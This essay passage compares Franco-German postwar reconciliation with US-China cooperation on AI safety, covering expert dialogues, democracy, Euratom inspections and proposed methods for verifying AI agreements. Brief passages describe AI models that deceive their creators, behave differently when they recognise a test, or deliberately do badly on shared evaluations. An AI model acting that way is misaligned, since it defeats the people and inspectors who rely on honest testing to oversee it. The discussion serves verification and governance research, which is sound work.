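Most of these studies were surveys, and tolerant people are more likely to seek out contact. Pettigrew and Tropp replied that the experiments in their collection showed larger effects than the surveys. In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green included only studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later, which left 27. Contact reduced prejudice by an average of about 0.39 standard deviations, but by less where the prejudice was racial or ethnic. None of the 27 studies examined racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, the group that includes most voters and nearly all officials.

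Several field experiments show that the effects of contact can be narrow. In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa assigned Christian footballers who had fled Islamic State either to all-Christian teams or to teams with some Muslim players. Those on mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims six months later, but not noticeably more willing to mix with Muslim strangers. In Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren placed young Christian and Muslim men in 16-week computer classes, some mixed and some single-religion. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice, though men in them discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes. In India, Matt Lowe ran a cricket league for men of different castes. Having teammates from other castes led to more cross-caste friendships, but playing against men from other castes tended to reduce them. This is discouraging for diplomacy, because negotiators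 usually meet as opponents.

A survey taken only after an exchange can also overstate its effect, because the students who went abroad may already have been more favourable to Europe than those who stayed at home. Iain Wilson's 2011 study of Erasmus, the European Union's student exchange programme, followed students over time. It found that those who chose Erasmus were already more favourable to Europe and that going abroad did little to change their views. Theresa Kuhn argued in 2012 that such programmes fall short of their aim because university students are mostly pro-European anyway. However, Florian Stoeckel's 2016 study of German students found that contact with other foreign students strengthened their sense of being European.

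The Youth Office has one advantage over Erasmus: it also reaches schoolchildren and apprentices, and a fifth of its participants come from groups that rarely go abroad. But even a generous estimate of its direct effect on public opinion is small. Ten million participants would be about 7% of the two countries' present population. If each became more favourable by 0.39 standard deviations, average opinion would move by less than 0.03 standard deviations, enough to turn an even split into 51 to 49. Any larger effect must have come through host families, friends and local newspapers, or through participants who later held public office.

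### Did trust come first?

The dates suggest that much of the trust came before the mass exchanges. In US Information Agency polls from 1954 onward, French opinion of West Germany was divided at best in the mid-1950s but clearly favourable by the early 1960s, when the Youth Office had barely started work. Vion and Krotz both treat the years up to 1963 as the period of reconciliation. Exchanges and town partnerships then expanded greatly in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and Krotz describes the purpose of this expansion as protecting what the two countries had already achieved.

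Exchanges may still have helped to keep opinion favourable. *Shaping Europe* (2013) counts these ties among the features that made the relationship resilient. *Views of young people in France and Germany* (2023), a Kantar survey of about 3,000 people aged 16 to 25 for the Franco-German Youth Office, found optimism about Franco-German cooperation. These young people also grew up with open borders and a common currency, so later polls like this one can't show how much exchanges contributed. A better test would compare towns that twinned early with similar towns that did not, using polls from before and after twinning, but nobody appears to have done this for the 1950s.

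In *Sorry States* (2008), the political scientist Jennifer Lind finds that France and West Germany reconciled before West Germany had done much to atone, so apology does not explain the early trust either. Adenauer acknowledged in 1951 that Germans had committed "unspeakable crimes", and his government paid reparations to Israel. But West German commemorations in the 1950s focused largely on German suffering, and a fuller reckoning began only in the later 1960s. French leaders did not press for more, perhaps partly because doing so would have drawn attention to French collaboration with the Nazis.

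Lind thinks that denying or glorifying past violence damages relations, but that elaborate apologies can provoke a nationalist backlash at home, as they have in Japan. West Germany did enough to avoid denial. This makes the lack of a shared reckoning in the AI case less serious than Gardner Feldman's four factors suggest.

De Gaulle and Adenauer also made symbolic gestures. De Gaulle invited Adenauer to his family home in September 1958. In July 1962 the two men prayed together during Adenauer's visit to France, and de Gaulle toured West Germany that September. Krotz, in *Social Content of the International Sphere*, argues that such acts gave the relationship its meaning and set a standard by which people judged later policy. The gestures demanded little of either government, but they followed a decade of more difficult steps, so the public had reason to believe them.

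Scientific cooperation began in 1945, when the French army recruited German weapons scientists and put them to work at Saint-Louis, near the German border. The two governments turned the laboratory into a joint institute in 1958, by which time West Germany was in NATO. They founded a neutron research centre in Grenoble in 1967, and the Franco-German Council of Ministers (2026) lists joint AI research by Germany's DFKI and France's INRIA. French and German scientists could share sensitive work because their governments had already become allies.

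### Unofficial American and Chinese talks on AI

The United States and China are not allies. Their experts' longest-running unofficial dialogue on AI and security began in October 2019, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center counted 14 rounds by June 2026, about two a year. Two private foundations paid for the early meetings, held in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The dialogue continued while official talks lapsed for 28 months after May 2024.

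Its most concrete product is a shared glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions helped show where the two sides see risks differently. That could help with ambiguous phrases such as "secure and controllable".

A separate series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), brings together mainly scientists. The computer scientists Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started it in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. The IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice that September, called for emergency planning and independent research on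 verification. At the 2025 meeting in Shanghai, participants called on governments and researchers to keep AI under human control, according to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*.

The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on criminals and terrorists. The signatories expected that within a year people with little technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities that only states have now. They asked governments to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and to work together on prevention, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Tsinghua published this in early June, about three weeks after Bessent described much the same danger following the Beijing summit, so the scientists may have been following the governments'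 agenda as much as setting it.

Experts from both countries also write technical documents together. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The July 2026 edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), covers ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI and to test models securely. Russell, Yao and Zhang also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how dangerous it is.

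Nobody appears to have measured whether any of this changed what officials did, though there are hints that it did. In an article on the unofficial talks, DefenseScoop (2024) quoted the opinion that without them AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results of Biden and Xi's 2023 meeting. Organisers of the Beijing scientists' meeting reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic about the statement. However, officials can be enthusiastic without committing to anything, and neither government has since made the red lines law.

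In May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy research institute in Beijing, used the *International AI Safety Report* to argue that AI risk had become a global problem (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). So the joint scientific work did reach people who advise on Chinese policy, although the citation doesn't show that it affected any policy decision.

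Who attends also limits what the talks can do. China-US Focus has criticised unofficial AI dialogues for drawing most of their participants from foreign policy or the military, with few technical experts or people from industry. The scientists' meetings partly make up for this. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed that official talks still matter because they show approval from the top in Beijing. Chinese experts may hesitate to share much without that approval.

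### Students, researchers and visas

The United States and China already have contact on a much larger scale than these meetings, though it is shrinking. Childs (2026), in *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students*, reports 254,458 Chinese students in the United States in 2025/26, 4% fewer than the year before. About 114,000 were graduate students, 75,000 were undergraduates, and 62,000 were on a scheme that lets students work in their field, usually after graduating. The total has fallen for six years in a row and is down almost a third from its peak of about 373,000 in 2019/20.

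American policy has been contradictory. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields. Later that year Trump promised visas for 600,000 Chinese students, according to Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US*. In July 2026 his administration issued a rule limiting foreign students' stays to four years, but a federal court blocked it in September, before it took effect. In October the administration proposed charging universities $70,000 for each student who joins the work scheme and $30,000 for an extension, 凤凰网 reports. The rule and the proposed fees cover all foreign students, while an order from 2020 specifically bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to the Chinese military's technology programmes.

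Beijing also restricts travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal secrets. Other reports that spring said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The people whose contact would be most useful for AI safety are therefore among those who find it hardest to travel.

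Many Chinese AI researchers already work in America. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had come from China, slightly more than came from the United States. A 2025 Carnegie study found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working in America in 2019 were still there. These researchers understand both research communities, but working closely with old colleagues in China can make either government suspicious of them. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns that AI security should not become an excuse for restricting scientific exchange or the movement of researchers.

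The rise in student numbers before 2020 is also a reason not to expect too much from exchange. Chinese enrolment in the United States almost tripled between 2009/10 and 2019/20. Over the same decade, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose from 36% to 73% in Pew Research Center surveys. The students did not cause that change, but they did not prevent it either. Far fewer Americans studied in China, so a body with the Youth Office's reciprocity rule would not have funded the exchange.

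### Voters and experts

Mass exchange served a different purpose from contacts between AI experts, because it was meant to make hostility unpopular. A French politician who attacked Germany in the 1980s risked annoying the twinning committee, the teachers of German and the parents whose children had stayed with German families. In the trust model, this lowers T, the payoff from exploiting the other side, because a leader who did so would face opposition at home. The evidence suggests that average opinion changed modestly, but thousands of organised local groups can influence politicians even when most voters have no strong view.

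A few hundred AI experts cannot provide that kind of support. Few voters have heard of them, and many would distrust an American scientist who argued for sharing more with China. Experts can instead help governments judge the danger correctly. If they persuade each government that its own AI programmes could cause a disaster, cooperation will require less trust. They can also work out in advance what an incident report should contain, so that officials have a format ready to adopt when leaders want a quick agreement.

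A US-Chinese version of the Youth Office would have to send about 2.2 million young people abroad each year to match the original's relative size, because the two countries have about 1.75 billion people, against roughly 150 million in France and Germany. Xi's 2023 invitation to 50,000 young Americans over five years comes to 10,000 a year, in one direction. Even if a full-scale programme existed, today's teenagers would need decades to reach senior posts, and public opinion restrains the Chinese government less directly than it restrains an elected one. For AI safety in the next few years, contact between experts is more realistic, but it will have little public support if relations between the governments get worse.

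## Shared democracy, openness and inspection

France and West Germany were both democracies throughout their reconciliation, while China is a one-party state. This may be the most obvious reason to doubt the comparison with AI. A French official in the 1950s could learn a good deal about West Germany's plans from its newspapers and published parliamentary debates, but an American official can learn much less about China's AI programmes from such sources. How much this weakens the comparison depends on what democracy did for France and West Germany.

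### What democracy did in Bonn and Paris

Democracy may have given France and West Germany leaders who answered to voters, promises that parliaments debated and ratified in public, and a press and parliament through which each could watch the other.

West German voters rewarded Adenauer for tying the country to its western neighbours. His Christian Democrats rose from 31% of the vote in 1949 to 45% in 1953 and just over 50% in 1957. The Social Democrats, who had opposed the ECSC, changed their position as they kept losing. They voted for the common market in 1957, and in June 1960 one of their leaders, Herbert Wehner, told the Bundestag that the party accepted the alliance with the West. After that, France had less to fear from a change of government in Bonn. Accountability was less helpful in France, which had about twenty governments between 1947 and 1958. Its deputies rejected the European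 army that a French prime minister had proposed.

Public ratification let each government see how much support the other had for the ECSC treaty. The National Assembly approved it in December 1951 by 377 votes to 233, and the Bundestag followed in January 1952 by 232 to 143. Each side also learned from the debates who opposed the treaty and why. In 1994 James Fearon argued that leaders who make a threat in public suffer politically at home if they back down, which makes the threat more believable. The same reasoning applies to a promise that a parliament has voted for.

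West Germany's free press could expose what ministers wanted to hide. In October 1962 the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that a NATO exercise had found the West German army badly unprepared. Police arrested its publisher and several journalists, and the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, misled the Bundestag about his part in the affair. The outcry forced him out of office within two months. But the press did not bring everything to light. In 1957 Strauss had secretly agreed to work on nuclear weapons with France and Italy.

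### Did shared democracy bring peace?

Democracies have rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. Michael Doyle revived interest in this pattern in 1983, drawing on Immanuel Kant's argument that citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. Other scholars add that democracies are used to settling disputes by bargaining and expect the same from each other. They also argue that open debate makes it hard to prepare a surprise attack. On this view, France and Germany stopped being a danger to each other mainly because West Germany became a democracy.

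It is easier to show that democracies have kept peace with each other than to explain why. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found in 1995 that democracies were not clearly more peaceful towards each other before 1914, and suggested that the Cold War gave them common interests after 1945. Sebastian Rosato argued in 2003 that American power accounts for much of the peace among democracies, and he also explains European integration by the Soviet threat. France and West Germany were both democracies, shared an enemy and had American protection, so we can't tell from their case which of these explanations is right.

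France and Germany had also both been democracies in the 1920s, but French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 after Germany fell behind on reparations. The two governments improved relations later in the decade, but that improvement ended when German democracy collapsed in 1933. In 1950, France needed to know whether German democracy would last this time.

When Schuman made his proposal in 1950, there was little evidence that West German democracy would last. The Bundestag had first met only eight months earlier. The occupying powers could still disallow West German laws, and they controlled the country's foreign relations, so West Germany had no foreign ministry until 1951. In a poll that year asking when Germany had been best off, about 40% of West Germans named the Nazi years before the war and only 2% named the present. A neo-Nazi party also won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony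 that year, and the constitutional court banned it in 1952. Samuel Huntington's test for a settled democracy is that power has changed hands peacefully twice, and West Germany did not pass it until 1982.

France could risk reconciliation in 1950 without confidence in German democracy because it had the occupation and American protection to rely on. Democracy better explains why the relationship lasted, since by the 1960s French leaders could see that West German voters kept choosing parties that supported reconciliation.

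### What Washington and Beijing lack

Chinese voters cannot remove Xi, the Communist Party controls the press, and China's legislature does not reject treaties that the leadership wants. The United States, like France and West Germany, has competitive elections, a free press and a legislature that can reject treaties, but these do little to make its AI promises credible. Trump and Xi announced their AI agreements without asking either legislature to ratify them. Elections have also made American policy less predictable, since Trump cancelled Biden's main order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it. American companies keep their strongest models to themselves, so neither the press nor Congress can easily see what those models can do.

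Authoritarian states have only a partial substitute for accountability to voters. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that senior officials in many of these states can punish a leader who breaks his word by removing him. This check is weaker where one man dominates his party, as Xi does. Public ratification is easier to replace. Each government could write the same rule into its own law, so that its companies would have to follow the rule and foreigners could read it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national rules of this kind and later having an international agency check that governments enforce them.

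Openness is the easiest of the three to replace, because inspectors can look for themselves. China is already more open than the United States in one respect, because foreigners can download and test its open models, as the British and Americans did with Kimi K3, while Chinese testers cannot do this with the best American models. But a published model reveals little about a company's unreleased models.

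### How Euratom inspected its members

In March 1957, the six ECSC countries signed a treaty creating Euratom, a common body for nuclear energy. A civil reactor produces plutonium as well as electricity, so each country's nuclear industry might help it build a bomb.

Companies had to declare the main technical features of their plants and what they would use nuclear material for. They also had to keep records of the ore, uranium and plutonium they used, produced or moved. Inspectors worked for Euratom's own Commission and had a right of access to the places, records and people involved. A government could send an official along with them, as long as this did not delay them. If a company turned inspectors away, the Commission could ask the president of the European Court for an order, and he had three days to decide. Penalties ranged from a warning to taking away the plant's nuclear material.

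Inspectors compared the records with what was in the plant:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material measured at a plant never exactly matches the records, because measurements are imperfect. A plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be missing 8 kg without anyone knowing for sure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, treats that amount as enough for a bomb. Modern inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as scales.

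Euratom checked whether nuclear material went to its declared use, which did not have to be peaceful. Its inspectors had no access to material that a country was processing for defence or storing at a military site. This exemption suited France, which tested its first bomb in February 1960. West Germany, which had promised not to make nuclear weapons, had no use for the exemption.

In the 1960s the Soviet Union complained that Euratom amounted to allies inspecting themselves, and in 1973 Euratom's members without nuclear weapons agreed to let the IAEA inspect them too. China would have the same complaint about AI inspectors drawn from America's allies.

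Euratom's six members were all democracies, so its record also can't show that inspection works without democracy. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles is better evidence. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) credits new ways of checking missiles with making that treaty possible. But Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the Soviet Union at the time, so even this treaty did not rely on inspection alone.

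### How often inspectors must catch a cheat

In the trust model, inspection shortens the time during which cheating pays. Suppose that inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat each month, and that cooperation then ends for good. With δ again standing for how much each month counts relative to the one before, an exploiter keeps the bargain when

d ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P)).

With R = 3 and P = 2, the inspectors need at least this chance of success each month:

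| How much each month counts relative to the one before | Cheating gains a little (T = 4) | Cheating gains a lot (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 37% |
| 90% | 11% | 78% |
| 80% | 25% | No inspection is good enough |

Even weak inspection could support a promise to report incidents, because a government would gain little by breaking it. It would gain much more by breaking a promise not to train a much stronger model. If it also thinks the race will end soon, even perfect monthly inspection would not deter it, because one month of cheating would be worth the punishment.

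### Four ways to check an AI agreement

| Check | What it detects | What it would reveal to a rival | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips that disappear between the factory and their declared site | Total computing power and its rough location | Some location checks could start in about a year |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips at a declared site, or declared chips that have left | Exact sites, layout and power supply, which would help a spy or saboteur | Possible now if governments admit inspectors |
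| Monitoring of large training runs | Runs that break an agreed limit | Little if the security holds, and models and methods if it fails | Needs years of development |
| Shared model tests | Dangerous abilities in a declared model | Test methods, and perhaps ways to bring out those abilities | Simple versions soon, but not yet safe against spies |

Belfield proposes a chip registry that would give every advanced chip an identity number and record each transfer. Few companies would have to take part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory those processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

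A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 km. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

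In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University says that he and his colleagues assessed five ways to check a chip's location and found only timed signals and physical inspections accurate and secure enough. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The Chip Security Act, proposed in Congress, would require some form of tracking. The American chip industry's trade group called the bill's demands "potentially infeasible", but one of its sponsors says that Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes checks that could start in about a year.

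All of this is meant to catch smugglers. A registry shared with China would be harder to set up. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Declaring those chips would mean admitting to the smuggling, so the US government would probably have to offer an amnesty. China would also have to declare the chips it makes itself.

Data-centre inspection is the closest AI equivalent to what Euratom did. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could be done immediately. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), goes further and would have inspectors continuously measure power, heat and network traffic at declared sites. The United Nations'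 *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that American, European and Chinese rules already ask developers to report on their own systems, but that these reports don't replace outside oversight. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI data centres away from military sites, so that they can let inspectors in with less risk.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, so a data centre would record how it used its chips and show that too little computing time was left over for a forbidden training run. This applies Euratom's method of accounting for plutonium to computing time, and it has the same weakness, since a small percentage missing from a large total can still be a dangerous amount. A centre with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do roughly 3 × 10²⁶ calculations in three months. If 1% of them are unaccounted for, the gap is 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, three times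 the limit that the draft treaty sets for a whole training run.

The records could be false. To guard against this, the developer could save a digital fingerprint of the model at each stage of training. Inspectors would then pick some stages at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the fingerprints match. If 5% of the record is false, repeating 60 stages has a 95% chance of exposing it, so inspectors would not have to redo the whole run. Another approach is to slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hinder training, which requires chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data, more than answering users' questions, which mostly involves sending out text. Scher and Thiergart think slowing the connections would need only minor changes to existing equipment.

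*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines six largely independent checks: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Several weak checks can be strong in combination. If three checks were fully independent and each had a 40% chance of catching a violation in a given month, together they would reach the 78% in the table above. But a government that controls the police, the suppliers and the staff could defeat several at once. The three checks that rely on people are the closest to being ready, but they work best in an open society. An American engineer who found a secret programme could go to a newspaper or to Congress, while a Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by speaking out. Washington might therefore fear that its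 own violations would be exposed and China's would not.

Shared tests of models are vulnerable to two kinds of deception. A developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or its model might deliberately do badly. Model fingerprints can expose the first but not the second. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, built and guarded by both countries, where each could run secret tests on the other's secret model and only the results would come out. The chips needed to keep each side's secrets from the other already exist, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could withstand attack by a determined state. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two governments exchange testing methods, which would avoid this problem but would not verify anything.

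Some Chinese experts support outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and notes that cryptography can prove that something happened without revealing a model's contents. Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on the subject on 24 November 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, some of which Shih, Song and colleagues consider much closer to use than others.

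Harack and colleagues also rate types of agreement by how verifiable they are. They judge that agreements to pool resources, such as the ECSC, are verifiable today because members can see what a joint institution is doing. Rules on what data centres compute are not yet verifiable but could be after about five years of serious effort. Rules on AI weapons would remain hard to check even then. The promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen, that humans will be involved in military decisions, belongs in this last group.

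### Do American and Chinese documents agree on the risks?

Inspectors need an agreed list of things to look for. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Bilingual researchers went through the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they described. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether the two countries' views overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They did not publish a measure of how often they disagreed.

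| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems, too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety, consulting outside groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, and systems that are fragile or hard to explain | Model tests, outside audits, licensing, labelling AI content |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure, controls on data and compute, risk assessments, liability |

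The moderate overlap is encouraging for shared model tests, though it hides some large differences. American documents covered whether a model would make it easier to build a biological weapon, while a Chinese testing institute listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, along with gambling and pornography. The overlap was weak on disclosure and on controlling compute, which is worse for chip registries and inspections because they depend on both.

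The documents date from 2024 or earlier, and the American side relies heavily on the Biden order that Trump cancelled. Xiao thinks both governments have since begun to treat AI safety as a strategic issue, but adds that Beijing has not published clear aims for the dialogue. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine Chinese bodies with a stake in AI and finds that none has clear authority to assess the risks of the most advanced models. American and British testers therefore have no obvious Chinese counterpart.

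### Can AI be hidden?

One argument against using Euratom as a precedent is that inspecting AI is hopeless. Unlike with plutonium, anyone who has an AI model can copy it in minutes and carry it away on a few disks. The model gives off no radiation, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. If a company publishes a model, no government can recall it.

The usual reply is that training a new frontier model still takes thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and large cooling equipment. Belfield adds that the supply chain for AI chips is narrower than that for nuclear materials. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

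The strength of this reply depends on the limit inspectors enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals. The strictest, the draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. Two others would set the limit at 10²⁷. The times below assume that each chip in a secret data centre runs at about 40% of an H100's top speed.

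| H100 chips at a secret site | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ | How easy it is to spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months | Very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Usually visible from space unless disguised |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 79 years | Cooling looks like a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 100 | 10 months | Centuries | Fits in a shipping container |

A limit of 10²⁷ is therefore fairly safe from secret sites, but a limit of 10²⁴ is not. The evidence on visibility is thin, because it rests mainly on one analyst's program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program found every site that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips have no traceable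 owner, so a cheat might not need to buy new ones. It could also spread one training run over many small sites.

Cheating also becomes easier over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 10,000 in a little over two years, and fewer than 600 in five. Harack and colleagues think it would also take five years to make rules for data centres verifiable. They allowed for such fast progress and still think the rules could work, provided that inspectors monitor small data centres as well as large ones. Inspectors would first have to find nearly all the chips, and they would have far fewer missing chips to look for if a registry started now rather than in 2031.

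## What other pairs of former enemies show

France and West Germany had nearly everything in their favour. Both were democracies, the United States protected them, the Allies had disbanded the German army, and the two countries built strong joint institutions. Because they had so many advantages, their success alone can't show which ones mattered. Other pairs of former enemies had only some of these advantages.

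The political scientist Yinan He (2011), in *Comparing Post-War (West) German–Polish and Sino-Japanese Reconciliation*, distinguishes three levels of reconciliation, which are useful for comparing pairs of former enemies. Without reconciliation, former enemies expect war and have no diplomatic ties. In shallow reconciliation, they have diplomatic ties and some trade, but neither is sure that the other has given up force, and territorial disputes remain unresolved. In deep reconciliation, both consider war unthinkable, they have no territorial disputes, and their peoples generally like each other.

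### West Germany and Poland

More than six million Polish citizens died in the Second World War, about half of them Jews. Poland then received German land up to the rivers Oder and Neisse and expelled most of the Germans living there. West Germany refused for more than two decades to recognise the new border. West Germany belonged to NATO, while communist Poland belonged to the Soviet alliance.

As in France, churches acted before governments. In November 1965 Poland's Catholic bishops wrote to the German bishops, offering forgiveness and asking for it. The Polish government and some German politicians criticised such contacts, according to Gardner Feldman. Official policy changed after Willy Brandt became West German chancellor in 1969, when relations between the superpowers were already easing. In a treaty of December 1970, both countries renounced force. West Germany also accepted Poland's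 western border, but only on its own behalf, so a future united Germany could have reopened the question.

Trade between West Germany and Poland grew sevenfold within a decade. From 1972, historians from the two countries met twice a year to compare school textbooks, and they published recommendations in 1976. Yinan He cites a study of three West German textbooks, which found that more than 90% of the later changes to their coverage of Polish history followed these recommendations. The share of West Germans who accepted the border with Poland rose from 22% in 1964 to 62% in 1972.

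West Germany, a democracy, and communist Poland had thus settled a good deal despite belonging to opposing alliances, but by the end of the 1970s relations were stagnating. Poland's government imposed martial law in 1981. The relationship was still shallow when communism fell in 1989, and it got worse before it improved. Chancellor Kohl would not confirm the German-Polish border before German unification, and the new Polish prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, responded by suggesting that Soviet troops stay in Poland for the time being. In autumn 1990, 70% of Poles had little or no trust in Germany.

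Germany signed a border treaty with Poland in November 1990 and a friendship treaty in June 1991, and promised to support Poland's entry into Western institutions. Poland joined NATO in 1999 and the European Union in 2004. By 2002, 80% of Poles thought reconciliation with Germany was possible. The two countries continued to quarrel over the past, and in 2022 a nationalist Polish government demanded about €1.3 trillion in reparations, but neither country feared an attack by the other.

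Yinan He gives much of the credit to the historians and to German apologies. The Polish historian Jakub Polit (2023), in *German-Polish Reconciliation and Sino-Japanese Reconciliation*, credits the Catholic Church and shared membership of NATO and the European Union. Poland also became a democracy, Germany settled the border and Soviet troops went home, all within a few years, so one can't use this case to tell these explanations apart. The 1970 treaty is more informative, because the two governments signed it before any of this happened.

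### China and Japan

Japan's war in China from 1937 to 1945 killed at least 10 million Chinese people, and some estimates are twice as high. The two governments opened diplomatic relations in 1972 and signed a friendship treaty in 1978. In several ways they had a better start than West Germany and Poland. China and Japan both feared the Soviet Union. Japan accounted for about 26% of China's trade in 1977, while West Germany accounted for 14.5% of Poland's, by Polit's figures. American troops in Japan also gave China some protection against Japanese rearmament, as President Nixon pointed out in Beijing in 1972.

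Yet relations worsened in the 1980s, while the Soviet threat remained. China protested in 1982 over reports that Japan's education ministry was softening textbook accounts of the war. In 1985 Chinese students demonstrated after Japan's prime minister officially visited the Yasukuni Shrine, which honours Japan's war dead, including convicted war criminals. In a 2004 poll only 6% of Chinese respondents felt close to Japan. Of those who did not, 62% said that Japan had not properly faced its history, and 7% mentioned its alliance with the United States. In November 2025, China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan after the Japanese prime minister said that an attack on Taiwan could justify a military response.

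Yinan He blames what she calls national mythmaking. Leaders gain support at home by glorifying their own nation, excusing its crimes or blaming foreigners. In 1972 it suited both the Chinese and Japanese governments to say that a small group of militarists had started the war and that ordinary Japanese people were also its victims. This myth let Japan's conservatives avoid harder questions and let Beijing explain why it was befriending Japan. China gave up its claim to reparations, and nobody set up a textbook commission.

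The arrangement broke down when leaders found other versions of history more useful. Japanese conservatives wanted to restore national pride. The Chinese Communist Party needed a new source of support, especially after it crushed the protests of 1989, and it gave Japanese atrocities much more space in schools and museums. Each side then took the other's account of the past as a sign of hostile intentions.

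Polit thinks this puts too much blame on Japan. Its leaders apologised repeatedly, and fewer than one in a thousand schools used the textbook that Beijing protested about in 2001. When the Japanese prime minister tried to express remorse in 1972, Mao Zedong laughed and said that the invasion had helped the communists take power. Polit doubts that a dictatorship can reconcile with a former enemy, since it can revive the old hatred whenever it needs support.

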